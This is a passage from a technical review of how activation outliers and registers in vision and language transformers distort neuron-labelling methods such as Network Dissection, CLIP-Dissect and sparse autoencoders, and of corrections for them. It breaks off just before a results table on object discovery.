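A probe can detect only a property that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because they are auxiliary networks that learn their own features and rebuild each vector from a few of them. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on registers and on high-norm patches from layer 8 of DINOv2-small. For each feature, they had Gemma 3, a language model that also takes images as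 input, describe the nine patches with the highest activations.

By these descriptions, register features correspond to high-level categories and high-norm features to background and texture. Varma and colleagues call high-norm patches a "texture sink", which seems to contradict Darcet and colleagues' finding that these patches contain little local information. But the method may have produced this result, because the descriptions are based on the image content where a feature is active, and high-norm patches tend to lie on plain background. Gemma 3 would describe that background even if the patch's vector identified an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture.

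Varma and colleagues' choice of DINOv2-small is another problem, because Darcet and colleagues saw no high-norm group in that model, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reports none either. Varma and colleagues selected the longest 2.37% of patch vectors, so their "texture sink" may describe ordinary patches with slightly longer vectors.

Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features and compared the model's representations with the originals. Similarity fell by 48.17% for register features and by 0.31% for high-norm features, which they take as evidence that register features matter far more. Removing the five least active register features lowered similarity by almost as much, 47.05%. They conclude that the damage comes from disrupting the registers in general, whatever the features mean.

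There may be a simpler explanation. The paper reports that each autoencoder uses exactly six features per token. If both groups of five came from the same six active features, they would share at least four. The autoencoder's errors could also contribute, since its reconstructions of register vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals.

They also set registers to their mean one at a time. Fixing one register made almost no difference, but fixing a second reduced similarity by about half. Mingjie Sun and colleagues fixed all four registers in a DINOv2 of the same size, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. The two teams measured different things, and the patch vectors may change a lot without affecting classification from the class token. Differences in how the teams computed or applied the means could also explain the conflict.

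### Features that move when the image shifts

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) test whether a feature keeps responding to the same part of an image when the crop shifts, without using descriptions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of three CLIP models. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and made two crops of each, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, so a feature that responds to local content should be active on the same patches in both.

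The Contextual Dependency Score measures how far a feature's activation moves between the two crops. It is the earth mover's distance between the two activation maps (the least total movement needed to turn one into the other), divided by the length of the grid's diagonal. Most features have low scores, but the smaller high-scoring group accounts for most of the activity on high-norm patches. In CLIP-B/16, the high-scoring group's average activation is 83.5 on high-norm patches and 1.7 on other patches, compared with 10.4 and 31.5 for the low-scoring group.

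High-norm patches often move to a different place after a shift of one patch. This is strong evidence that the pixels under a patch don't determine whether it has a high norm. It is weaker evidence that high-norm patches hold global information, because a constant with no information about the image would also score high if it moved from patch to patch.

Ro and colleagues address this by removing one group of features at a time and training new linear classifiers on the remaining features. The table also includes segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel and so depends more on local information. The segmentation score is mean IoU, in percent.

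| Model | Task | All features | High-scoring features removed | Low-scoring features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| CLIP-L/14 | ImageNet accuracy | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Segmentation | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | ImageNet accuracy | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Segmentation | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

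Removing the low-scoring features makes segmentation much worse, but the image class is still largely readable from what remains. This supports the idea that the high-scoring features contain information about the whole image. But what remains also includes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so some of the information may come from there. Removing the high-scoring features never reduces ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that their information is also available elsewhere, as it seems to be with registers.

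Ro and colleagues looked at examples and found that the low-scoring features matched recognisable objects and attributes. Many high-scoring features were active on images with no obvious common theme, although some sets of images were broadly related.

### Real variables that a concept list leaves out

Several of these findings don't fit a strict choice between "encodes a concept" and "serves the model's own computation". The last-layer outliers in Pythia-12B help the model choose words, and their effect can be clearly described as a preference for common words. Aircraft type is a concept, but the model makes it readable from its representation of a patch that may show only sky. Threshold labelling can go wrong in both cases even if no spike distorts the mask.

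An activation threshold keeps only the highest values, so it can mislabel a unit that tracks word frequency. Suppose a unit's value rises steadily with the frequency of the current word. Its top 0.5% of values would fall only on the most common words. If these are "the" and "a", which together make up 7.5% of the text, the IoU for "article" is 0.005/0.075, or 0.067. The unit would be labelled an article detector, although it also separates fairly common words from rare ones.

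With last-layer dimensions, the label can also end up on the wrong word. A dimension that responds when the next word is likely to be "the" is active on the current word, which is often "of" or "in". An analyst who labels the current word might call the dimension a preposition detector. An analyst who suspected this problem could fix it by labelling the next word instead.

Image classes are harder to label when the unit that detects them is active on high-norm patches. A pixel-level label for "aeroplane" doesn't cover the sky, so a unit that detects aeroplanes perfectly but is active on a patch of sky could have an IoU of zero. Applying the label to the whole image, as Broden does for scenes, wouldn't solve the problem. If 2.37% of the patches in every image are high-norm, the unit is most active on those patches in images of aeroplanes, and the rest of its mask falls at random, then the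 IoU stays below 0.03 whatever share of the images shows aeroplanes. This is because the unit is active on so little of each image. Network Dissection would leave the unit unlabelled, even though its highest activations identify the aeroplane images perfectly.

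## Labelling studies run on transformers

An outlier can change a unit's label only if it is among the values the analyst ranks. Researchers labelling transformer units have chosen these values in very different ways, usually for reasons unrelated to outliers.

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan and colleagues) compares IoU with other ways of ranking the units of language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider and colleagues) assigns concepts to ranges of a unit's values instead of to whole units. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studies LLaVA 1.5, which processes images and text together. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced a way to label image units without annotated images, and *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) applied it to every layer of four vision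 transformers. None of the five papers describes a step for setting aside outlier tokens or outlier dimensions.

| Study | Unit and where it is read | Tokens | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Hidden-state dimensions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, after LayerNorm | All annotated words | Values above a percentile, scored by IoU |
| Haider and colleagues | Hidden-state dimensions in the penultimate layer, after LayerNorm in BERT and before the next norm in GPT-2 and Llama | One per text | Ranking by mean absolute value, then a range around the mean |
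| Xu and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons, after the activation function | Visual and text tokens | The 50 samples with the highest values, scaled to the neuron's maximum |
| Oikarinen and Weng | Outputs of the encoder of ViT-B/16, probably after the final LayerNorm | Not specified | Images ranked by one number each |
| Dorszewski and colleagues | The 768 outputs of each block's last feed-forward layer, before the next norm | Depends on the CLIP-Dissect code | The same ranking, keeping labels that score above the layer's mean |

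### IoU on words

Fan and colleagues started with a concept, such as a part of speech, and ranked a layer's 768 dimensions by how well each one matched it. They compared IoU with five other ranking methods. One, Probeless, subtracts a dimension's average value on words without the concept from its average on words with it. The other four train classifiers to predict the concept and derive their rankings from the classifiers.

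Nobody knows the correct ranking of units, so the NeuronVote score measures how well a method agrees with the others. It is the overlap between the method's top units and a ranking that combines the other methods' choices. The table gives the average scores for part-of-speech tags in layers 1, 6 and 12.

| Model | IoU | Probeless | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.343, 0.380, 0.348 | 0.497, 0.550, 0.515 | 0.019, 0.021, 0.023 |
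| RoBERTa | 0.315, 0.338, 0.275 | 0.590, 0.589, 0.580 | 0.020, 0.019, 0.017 |
| XLM-R | 0.334, 0.320, 0.344 | 0.534, 0.590, 0.497 | 0.020, 0.017, 0.023 |

IoU does far better than chance but agrees with the other methods much less than Probeless does. Fan and colleagues suggest that IoU may select neurons that are consistently above the threshold regardless of the concept. That can't happen if each unit has its own top-quantile threshold, because every unit then exceeds its threshold equally often. Their explanation therefore applies only if units share a threshold, in which case outlier dimensions are the obvious candidates.

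Dimension 588 of RoBERTa, which had the highest value in every token vector that Luo and colleagues examined, could exceed a shared threshold on every word. Its IoU for any tag would then equal the tag's share of the data. Singular nouns make up 6,660 of the 40,137 words in the part-of-speech data, so the dimension would score 0.166 for them. A neuron active on 15% of those nouns and nothing else would score 0.15 and rank lower. Rare tags are less affected. For example, the dimension would score only 0.012 for modal verbs, such as "can" and "must", which account for 463 words.

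Researchers usually check a ranking by training a classifier on the selected units and measuring how well it predicts the concept. This would hardly reveal this mistake, because with 100 units from BERT, the classifier was 95% accurate on IoU's selection and 92% accurate on a random one. Agreement between methods isn't a reliable check either, because their rankings would also agree if the methods favoured the same outlier dimensions. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can skew the vote.

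They also propose a ranking called MeanSelect, which divides the Probeless difference by the unit's range on words with the concept. This prevents a unit from ranking highly just because all its values are large, but a single very large value can sharply lower the score. If a unit's average is 1 higher on nouns than on other words and its range on nouns is 10, its score is 0.1. If its value on one of the 6,660 nouns were 2,557, the score would drop to about 0.0005. LayerNorm prevents such large values in the three models tested, but they could occur in the raw residual stream of a Llama model.

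### One token per text

Haider and colleagues avoid most of these problems through their choice of tokens. They classify whole texts, such as news articles by topic, and record one token from each. In BERT this is the class token, which always comes first. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B it is the last token before the model predicts the topic, so the pool doesn't include spikes on the first token. In GPT-2 it is also always the same separator token. Each pool therefore contains only tokens that have the same role in their texts, and an extreme value that is the same in every text doesn't affect the order.

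The measured distributions support this. For Llama, the average kurtosis of a unit's values across texts was between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the data set, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. With 2,000 texts per topic, a unit with one dominant spike among its values would have a kurtosis of about 2,000. Each such unit would raise the average over the layer's 3,072 units by about 0.65, so there can't be many of them.

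The method then assigns each concept the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's mean for that concept. This works only because the pool contains no extreme activations. A single spike of 2,557 among 4,096 tokens would stretch the range to about −99 to 100, which includes every ordinary token and excludes the spike.

Outlier dimensions can still affect the choice of units, because Haider and colleagues rank units by their mean absolute value for each concept. A unit that is always near 50 ranks highly for every concept, even if it responds to none of them. In GPT-2, the top 30% of units for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlap by more than 60%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that single units encode several concepts, but some of the overlap may come from units with large constant values. A few outlier dimensions can't explain all of the overlap,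 since 30% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is 230 units, but any unit whose mean is far from zero also ranks higher for every concept as a result.

Another of their experiments suggests that the selected units are not mainly constants. For topics from DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, zeroing the top 30% of units in Llama raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.2. Setting each unit to its mean raised perplexity even more, by 7.4 to 8.8, whereas it should have prevented most of the damage if that damage came from deleting large constants. The model evidently needs the variation in these units, unlike the massive activations in earlier mean tests. When the researchers zeroed units only within the concept's range, perplexity rose only to 7.9.

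### A neuron for the first word of a sentence

Xu and colleagues recorded the activations of 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA 1.5 on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. They read each neuron right after the activation function. In a Llama-style block, this gives SiLU(W_gate h) before it is multiplied by W_up h, so the recorded values lack the second factor that helps to produce spikes.

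For each neuron, they kept the 50 samples with the highest activations and scaled them from 0 to 10, with the neuron's maximum at 10 and negative values set to 0. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an explanation of the neuron from five samples. A second step predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The average score was 0.240 for neurons that respond mainly to text.

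One of their examples is a neuron with high activation on the first word of each sentence, which matches GPT-4o's explanation. This probably isn't a first-token effect, although it resembles one. The neuron activates at the start of every sentence, whereas LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on at most two tokens per text. The description also comes after the image and the prompt, so its first word isn't the first token in the model's input.

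The neuron could be responding to capital letters, to common openings such as "The", or to the full stop before the word. Xu and colleagues report no test that separates these possibilities. An analyst could place the same words in the middle of a sentence, or remove the capitals, and see whether the activation persists. Reporting the neuron's value on the start-of-text marker would also help.

The scoring method would not flag a neuron that responds only to the first token. If the neuron's value is 10 on that token and 0 on all others, the explanation "first token of the text" predicts its values perfectly, with a correlation of 1. If the neuron's maximum falls on a fixed start-of-text marker, all 23,000 samples tie for the highest activation, so the choice of the top 50 is arbitrary.

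Scaling to the maximum could also affect how the study sorts neurons into types. A sample counts as activating a neuron through text if more than two text tokens have scaled values above 3, and through images if more than four visual tokens have scaled values above 2. A neuron with one or two huge values and many ordinary ones meets neither condition, so it would be classed as "unknown", a type Xu and colleagues suspect is redundant. For about 5.7% of neurons in LLaVA 1.5 and 12.8% in InternVL 2.5, another image-and-text model, at least 80% of the top samples fall into the unknown category.

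A pruning test gives some evidence that spikes don't play a large role here. Removing the 3.2% of neurons most clearly classed as unknown lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 64.1%, compared with 62.9% after removing random neurons. If the unknown group had included the neurons that write the massive activations, accuracy should have fallen much further, assuming that LLaVA depends on them as heavily as LLaMA2-7B does. The unknown group could still include neurons that have high values on spike tokens but don't help create the spikes.

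### One number per image

CLIP-Dissect avoids Network Dissection's spatial threshold. It uses CLIP, which represents images and words as vectors in a shared space, to measure how well each word fits each image. For each unit, Oikarinen and Weng reduce the unit's activations on each image to one number, rank the images by that number, and look for a word that fits the highest-ranking images better than it fits those of other units.

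Their preferred score for unit k and word t is

score(k, t) = Σ_x log(1 + w_k(x)(p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t).

Here p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns word t to image x. The weight w_k(x) falls from 0.998 for the unit's highest-ranking image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others. The last term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of other units in the layer.

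The score depends on which images are in the top 100, not on how large their values are. It works well in ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose output units have known meanings. With the class names as the word list, it identified 95.0% of these units correctly, compared with 15.9% for the cosine similarity between a unit's values and CLIP's values.

Whether outliers affect the ranking depends on how the analyst combines the tokens. Oikarinen and Weng usually average over all locations in convolutional networks, but they don't specify how they combine a vision transformer's tokens. Suppose an image has 197 tokens, and the mean of a unit's ordinary values varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some patches also have spikes of about 100, with a standard deviation of 5.

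If the analyst takes the mean over all tokens, each spike adds about 0.51 to an image's mean, five times the variation due to content. This doesn't affect the ranking if every image has exactly one spike, because all the means shift together. A difference of 5 in spike size changes the mean by only 0.025. But if most images have one or two spikes and 1% have four, the ranking depends on how many outlier patches an image has, and the top 100 of 50,000 images will all come from the 500 with four.

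If the analyst takes the maximum instead, the number for each image is the value of its largest spike, whatever the ordinary values are. Using the class token alone is the safest of these choices, because spikes on patches can then affect the number only through attention, and a spike on the class token itself does no harm if it is the same in every image.

A ranking driven by outlier patches could produce a convincing but false label. High-norm patches often lie in plain background, so images with many of them might be photographs of aeroplanes or birds against the sky. CLIP scores the whole image, so the label might be "airplane" even if the unit responds only to the number of blank patches. Oikarinen and Weng report a similar failure in ResNet-152, where CLIP-Dissect missed that a unit was simply active on white background.

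Ignoring location can also help. If a unit detects aeroplanes but is active on a patch of sky, its IoU with the aeroplane masks is low. CLIP-Dissect could still label the unit correctly because its labels depend only on which images activate the unit.

The evidence from ViT-B/16 covers only a selection of the most interpretable units. Many of them respond to places, such as kitchens or highways, although the model learned to classify objects. These units may summarise the whole image, but the examples can't show whether outlier tokens influenced the ranking.

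### Labels layer by layer

Dorszewski and colleagues used the original CLIP-Dissect code on four models with 12 blocks and 768 dimensions each: DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They ranked 113,305 images and chose labels from the 20,000 most common English words. In early layers, labels for colours and textures dominate, and each layer has fewer than 100 different concepts. Late layers each have about twice as many, mostly specific things such as objects and animals.

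The choice of units probably limits the effect of outliers. The units are the outputs of each feed-forward block, apparently read before the model adds them to the residual stream, so an outlier should appear only in the blocks that add it to the stream or cancel it. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, for example, the outputs of layer 6 would be most at risk.

The risk from outlier patches also differs among the four models. Darcet and colleagues saw no separate high-norm group in DINOv2 at this size, while Ro and colleagues found high-norm patches in CLIP-B/16. In late CLIP layers, an unusually large share of the labelled units, about a quarter, have labels for activities such as golf or cooking. Dorszewski and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which is plausible, but their study has no comparison that would rule out an effect of outlier patches.

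Repeated labels are not good evidence of contamination here. In the first layer of the model trained on labelled images, 19 units are labelled "green". Known high-norm patches appear much later in the network, so these units more likely respond to the colour.

The study's cut-off could hide a loss of label quality. The study keeps a label only if it scores above the mean for its layer, and on average 40% to 43% of units pass in every model. If outliers halved all the scores in one layer, the mean would halve too, and the same units would pass. A fixed cut-off would reveal such a drop. Oikarinen and Weng suggest 0.16 for their convolutional networks, although Dorszewski and colleagues note that scores depend on the images and the word list. An analyst could use the same images and word list for every layer, and use the fixed cut-off only to compare layers.

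### The missing direct test

No published study seems to measure how far outliers shift a dissection threshold in a transformer, or how many labels change as a result. A simple experiment would be to label the same units twice, once with all tokens in the pool and once without the outlier tokens, and count the labels that change. The model would run normally both times, so any change would come from the labelling procedure.

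The analyst has to identify outlier tokens by something other than the unit's own value, such as the length of the token's vector, because removing each unit's highest values would change many labels even if they were correct. Removing any tokens will also change some labels where two concepts have nearly equal scores, so a third run should remove the same number of ordinary tokens at random. For images, these ordinary tokens should come from similar background, so that both runs remove the same kind of content. The effect of outliers is the number of labels that removing outlier tokens changes, minus the number that removing ordinary tokens changes.

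Suppose that removing random tokens changes 2% of the labels in a layer of 11,008 neurons. If the neurons were independent, the standard error would be about 0.13 percentage points, so an extra half a point would be easy to distinguish from noise. But the same few tokens can affect many neurons, so they aren't independent, and the analyst should repeat the experiment on several samples of text.

LLaMA2-13B would be a good language model to start with, since only its first token has massive activations. Because both its spiking dimensions are negative, most label changes should involve units with large but not massive values on the first token, or units whose rank changes after normalisation. Nobody has counted these units. Running the test on texts of 128, 512 and 4,096 tokens would be a further check, because outliers should change more labels in short texts.

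For images, the analyst could test DINOv2 ViT-g, whose share of high-norm patches has been measured, and use a small DINOv2 without a separate high-norm group as a control. The analyst could compute IoU against Broden's annotations, then repeat the test with CLIP-Dissect, comparing the class token, the mean and the maximum. The CLIP-Dissect test would be quick, since Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of ResNet-50 with it in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

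A changed label isn't necessarily better. To see which label describes the unit's usual behaviour more accurately, the analyst could score both on ordinary tokens from new images or texts. Human ratings are a weaker check, because raters in a crowdsourced test of CLIP-Dissect gave randomly chosen words an average of 2.61 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for the method's labels. Units that carry information about the whole image on high-norm patches need separate treatment, because removing those patches would remove the activations that make the units informative. Their original labels could therefore be better.

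## Corrections and their measured effects

An analyst can correct for outliers by removing tokens, rescaling the values, replacing the threshold rule or changing the model. A correction that works for a layer-wide threshold may have no effect on a per-unit one. No published study seems to count how many labels any of these corrections changes, so the evidence comes from threshold arithmetic and measurements on related tasks.

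### Removing the outlier tokens

The most direct correction is to run the model normally and exclude the outlier tokens from labelling. If the list of outlier tokens is complete, each unit's outlier share falls to zero and the threshold T returns to its ordinary value. Excluding them also removes tokens whose rank changed only because normalisation shrank their activations.

The analyst has to remove these tokens from the mask and the concept counts as well as from the calculation of T. If outliers make up 0.5% of the lamp unit's positions and the analyst excludes them only when calculating T, they all exceed T and make up half of the mask. The IoU for "lamp" is then 0.12, compared with 0.18 when they are removed from all three.

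Correcting image patches takes an extra step, because bilinear interpolation spreads a patch's value as far as the centres of its neighbours. The analyst should replace the outlying value before upsampling the map, for example with the average of the surrounding patches, and leave that patch's area out of the count.

Dropping only the first token may not be enough in a language model. LLaMA2-7B also spikes on the first full stop or line break. In texts of 128 tokens, the one remaining spike per text makes up 0.79% of the pool, so a threshold set at the top 0.5% still falls among the spikes. With single sentences of 20 tokens, dropping the first token also discards 5% of the data, all from sentence openings. Adding a start-of-text marker to each sentence and dropping the marker instead should avoid this loss in models where the marker takes over the spike.

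For image patches, the analyst needs a cut-off for the length of the token's vector. If a histogram of the lengths has two separate groups, the cut-off belongs in the gap between them, which is how Darcet and colleagues chose 150 for DINOv2. The choice of layer also matters, because the longest vectors in DINOv2 ViT-L shrink in the last layer. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* therefore identifies the outliers one layer earlier.

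A fixed percentile cutoff on norm is easier to apply but can leave enough high-norm patches to fill most of a unit's mask. In DINOv2 ViT-g, 2.37% of patches have high norms. Removing the 2% with the highest norms leaves high-norm patches equal to 0.37% of the original pool, or 0.38% of the remaining one. If a unit takes its highest values on all of these leftover high-norm patches, they fill about three quarters of its mask. In a model without a high-norm group, the same rule removes 2% of patches even though they are ordinary.

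Attention maps are not a safe substitute for lengths, because the two can disagree, as they do in DINOv2 ViT-L.

How much harm removing tokens does depends on the information they contain. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* compares the 2% of tokens with the largest norms with the rest in six models, using linear probes trained on single tokens. The table gives the probes' accuracy at identifying the image's class and the token's position.

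| Model | Class, other tokens | Class, longest 2% | Position, other tokens | Position, longest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% |

In DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, removing the tokens with the largest norms discards the patches that best predict the image's class. In PVT-b2, the largest-norm tokens predict the class less well than other tokens but predict their own position perfectly, which would be easy if they always occurred in the same place. One place in a 7 × 7 grid accounts for 2.04% of all tokens, almost exactly the share that the percentile rule selects. If these tokens do always occur in one place, they resemble the first token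 of a text, and removing them loses little except that location.

Removing high-norm tokens can also bias the sample. Darcet and colleagues found that more than 20% of tokens at some grid positions in DINOv2 had high norms, and that these tokens were more common near the border. Concepts that tend to appear there, such as sky or floor, would lose more positions than concepts in the centre.

### Standardising each unit

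Standardising subtracts a unit's mean over the data from each of its values, then divides by the unit's standard deviation. Like batch normalisation, it keeps the values in the same order, so it can't correct a per-unit quantile mask.

Standardisation helps when units share a threshold. Before it, the ten outlier dimensions of LLaMA2-7B could fill up to 49% of a layer-wide quota. After it, their share would be about 0.24%, in proportion to their number, if their values were distributed like those of other units. Standardisation also improves rules that set the threshold as a fraction of a unit's maximum. Suppose a unit has a constant offset of 50, ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 1, and a maximum of 54. A threshold at 20% of the maximum is 10.8, so the unit is active at every position. Removing the offset lowers the maximum to 4 and the threshold to 0.8, and the unit is then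 active at about 21% of positions.

Spikes can make the correction fail, though, because they distort the mean and the standard deviation. One spike of 2,557 in 4,096 tokens gives a unit a standard deviation of 40. With a shared threshold of 2.6 standard deviations, an ordinary token would need a value of about 104 to count as active, and none comes close. The median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) are safer because one spike barely changes them.

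Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of subtracting the mean. They studied features that never activate on any input, which they call dead. Before training, feature i of a sparse autoencoder responds to a token vector x with

w_i·x = w_i·μ + w_i·(x − μ),

where w_i is the feature's weight vector and μ is the mean of all token vectors. The term w_i·μ is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no token can lift the feature above zero. If it is strongly positive, the feature is always active.

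The expected share of features that can never rise above zero depends on the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of the dimensions' standard deviations. For 100,000 tokens with roughly normal variation, this share is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is about 30% at γ = 8 and approaches 50% as γ grows. The autoencoders in the study keep only the 64 most active of 8,192 features on each token, so many other features never activate because they never reach the top 64.

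Simon and colleagues tested this account on 454 combinations of model and layer and found that γ predicted death rates well (a rank correlation of 0.89 for features that never reached the top 64). In the protein model ESM3, starting the autoencoder's bias at the centre of the data cut the initial share of dead features from 83% to nearly zero. This has the same effect as subtracting the centre from every token. GPT-2 changed little because its γ was already low.

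The features also matched more concepts after centring. On a middle layer of ESM3, an autoencoder with 8,192 features had a good match for 73 of 187 annotated protein properties without centring and 127 with it. A centred autoencoder with only 2,048 features matched 100. These counts are unusually direct evidence that a constant offset can hide concepts. But the autoencoder learned different features after centring, whereas centring a residual-stream dimension only shifts its values by a constant, so its quantile mask doesn't change.

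The study also measured how outlier tokens distort the mean. In 15 of 19 models, the arithmetic mean was close to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all token vectors. In the other four, a few very long token vectors made the arithmetic mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. For each model, the table gives the share of features that were dead before training in the layer where the choice mattered most.

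| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the ordinary mean gave worse results than making no correction. An analyst who standardises should therefore remove outlier tokens first or use a centre that they can't shift much, such as the geometric median. Simon and colleagues needed only 500 tokens to estimate the geometric median.

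### Rescaling each token

Dividing each token's vector by its length works like RMSNorm without the learned scales. It shrinks massive activations, which helps thresholds based on the mean and standard deviation but not those based on a per-unit quantile.

Dividing by the vector's length makes every unit's value depend on all the others, so spike tokens can enter the masks of units that are usually negative. Computing the length without the spiking dimensions would keep the remaining entries at a comparable size on every token. This variant appears to be untested, and it would not correct the spiking units themselves.

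Simon and colleagues found that normalising each token on ESM3 reduced the share of dead features after training from about 75% to about 20%. However, the autoencoder matched fewer protein properties than it did without any correction.

That result may not carry over to models with large spikes, because ESM3's token activations already have similar norms. Normalising them multiplied the measured γ by only 1.1. The drop in dead features may have come from the smaller overall scale, since the study also found that an autoencoder takes longer to learn a mean that is larger in absolute terms.

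Token rescaling is more clearly useful as a diagnostic than as a correction. Tokens with large activation norms inflate the standard deviations more than the means, which makes constant offsets look harmless. Rescaling raised γ by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and 5.3 across the layers of DINOv3-7B, with a maximum of 16.9. Without rescaling, DINOv3-7B layers with higher γ tended to have fewer dead features, the reverse of the true relationship. An analyst can measure offsets on rescaled tokens and still label units using the original values. Simon and colleagues similarly trained their autoencoders on unscaled activations.

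### Several ranges, or no threshold

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* labels several ranges of a unit's activation instead of only the top. La Rosa and Gilpin count a position as active if its value lies between τ₁ and τ₂, so the upper limit can exclude outliers. K-means sets these limits poorly on a spiking dimension because it assigns most of its clusters to the spikes. Ranges that each contain a fixed share of the positions avoid this problem.

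Suppose the first range holds the top 0.5% and each later range holds the next 0.5%. If the outlier share is 0.4%, outliers make up 80% of the first range and none of the second. A label from the second range would then be reliable, although it would describe slightly weaker responses. If the outlier share is 2.37%, the first four ranges would contain only outliers. All the published tests of these methods used convolutional networks, and La Rosa and Gilpin leave transformers to future work.

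Ranking measures don't require a threshold. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random position with the concept has a higher value than a random position without it. A unit unrelated to the concept has an AUC of 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, averages the share of positions that have the concept as the analyst moves down the ranking.

For a unit that ranks every concept position above all other ordinary positions, both scores would be 1 without outliers. If a share ρ of positions are outliers that rank higher still, and none of them falls on a concept that covers a share f of positions, then

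AUC = 1 − ρ/(1 − f), and

AUPRC = 1 − (ρ/f) ln(1 + f/ρ).

The table compares these scores with the highest possible IoU at a 0.5% quota, for a concept that covers 2% of positions.

| Outlier share ρ | Highest IoU | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.25% | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2.37% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

Outliers barely affect AUC because each one counts as a single position among many. Using AUC would also avoid the false sky detector described earlier. If sky covers 5% of the pixels, outliers make up 0.5% of positions, half of them fall on sky, and the unit's other activations are unrelated to sky, the AUC for sky is only 0.52.

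AUC can be high even when a unit matches a concept poorly. Suppose a concept covers 1% of positions and all of them rank in the unit's top 10%. The AUC is at least 0.9, but nine tenths of those top positions lack the concept. AUPRC, unlike AUC, is one of the five scores that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. An analyst could use AUPRC after removing known outlier tokens, and treat a large gap between a high AUC and a near-zero IoU as a sign that outliers have set the threshold.

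### Trained registers

Registers prevent high norms from arising on the image patches. Darcet and colleagues trained the model with registers and discarded them at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts in DINOv2 ViT-L. They used four in most experiments, which added less than 2% to the computation.

With registers, DINOv2's ImageNet classification accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 47.9. The normal patches held about as much local information as before. A probe identified the position of 65.8% of patches in the model with registers, compared with 66.3% of normal patches in the model without them.

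The analyst still has to leave the registers out of the pool. An image with 256 patches, a class token and four registers has 261 tokens. In the giant DINOv2, only one register carries the massive activations, but it makes up 0.38% of the pool and could fill 77% of the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

A model trained with registers is a good choice to study, but training with registers can't correct the labels of an existing model. Retraining produces new units, so dimension 300 of one model has no particular connection to dimension 300 of another. Architectures that avoid large spikes in language models have the same limitation.

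### Registers added at test time

Jiang and colleagues avoid retraining by using the register neurons to move the high norms to an extra token, which starts as a vector of zeros.

Overwriting the values of register neurons leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an analyst can compare the same unit before and after. Patches that would have become outliers can also keep their own content. The comparison doesn't work for the register neurons themselves, because any label for them would describe the intervention. The analyst also has to choose a norm cut-off and the number of neurons to edit, which was 10 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 100 for the image encoder of a LLaVA model.

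The edited models performed about as well as the originals. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, and its segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as with trained registers. The LLaVA model's average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

### Evidence from object discovery

The largest measured benefit of registers is in LOST, a method that locates objects in photographs without labels. LOST links every pair of patches whose vectors have positive similarity. It takes the patch with the fewest links as a seed and adds other patches that have few links and resemble the seed. It then marks every patch that, on average, resembles this set, and draws a box around the marked region that contains the seed. A few outlying vectors can disturb every step.

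The table gives the percentage of images in which the box correctly located an object, before and after adding registers. VOC and COCO are collections of annotated photographs.

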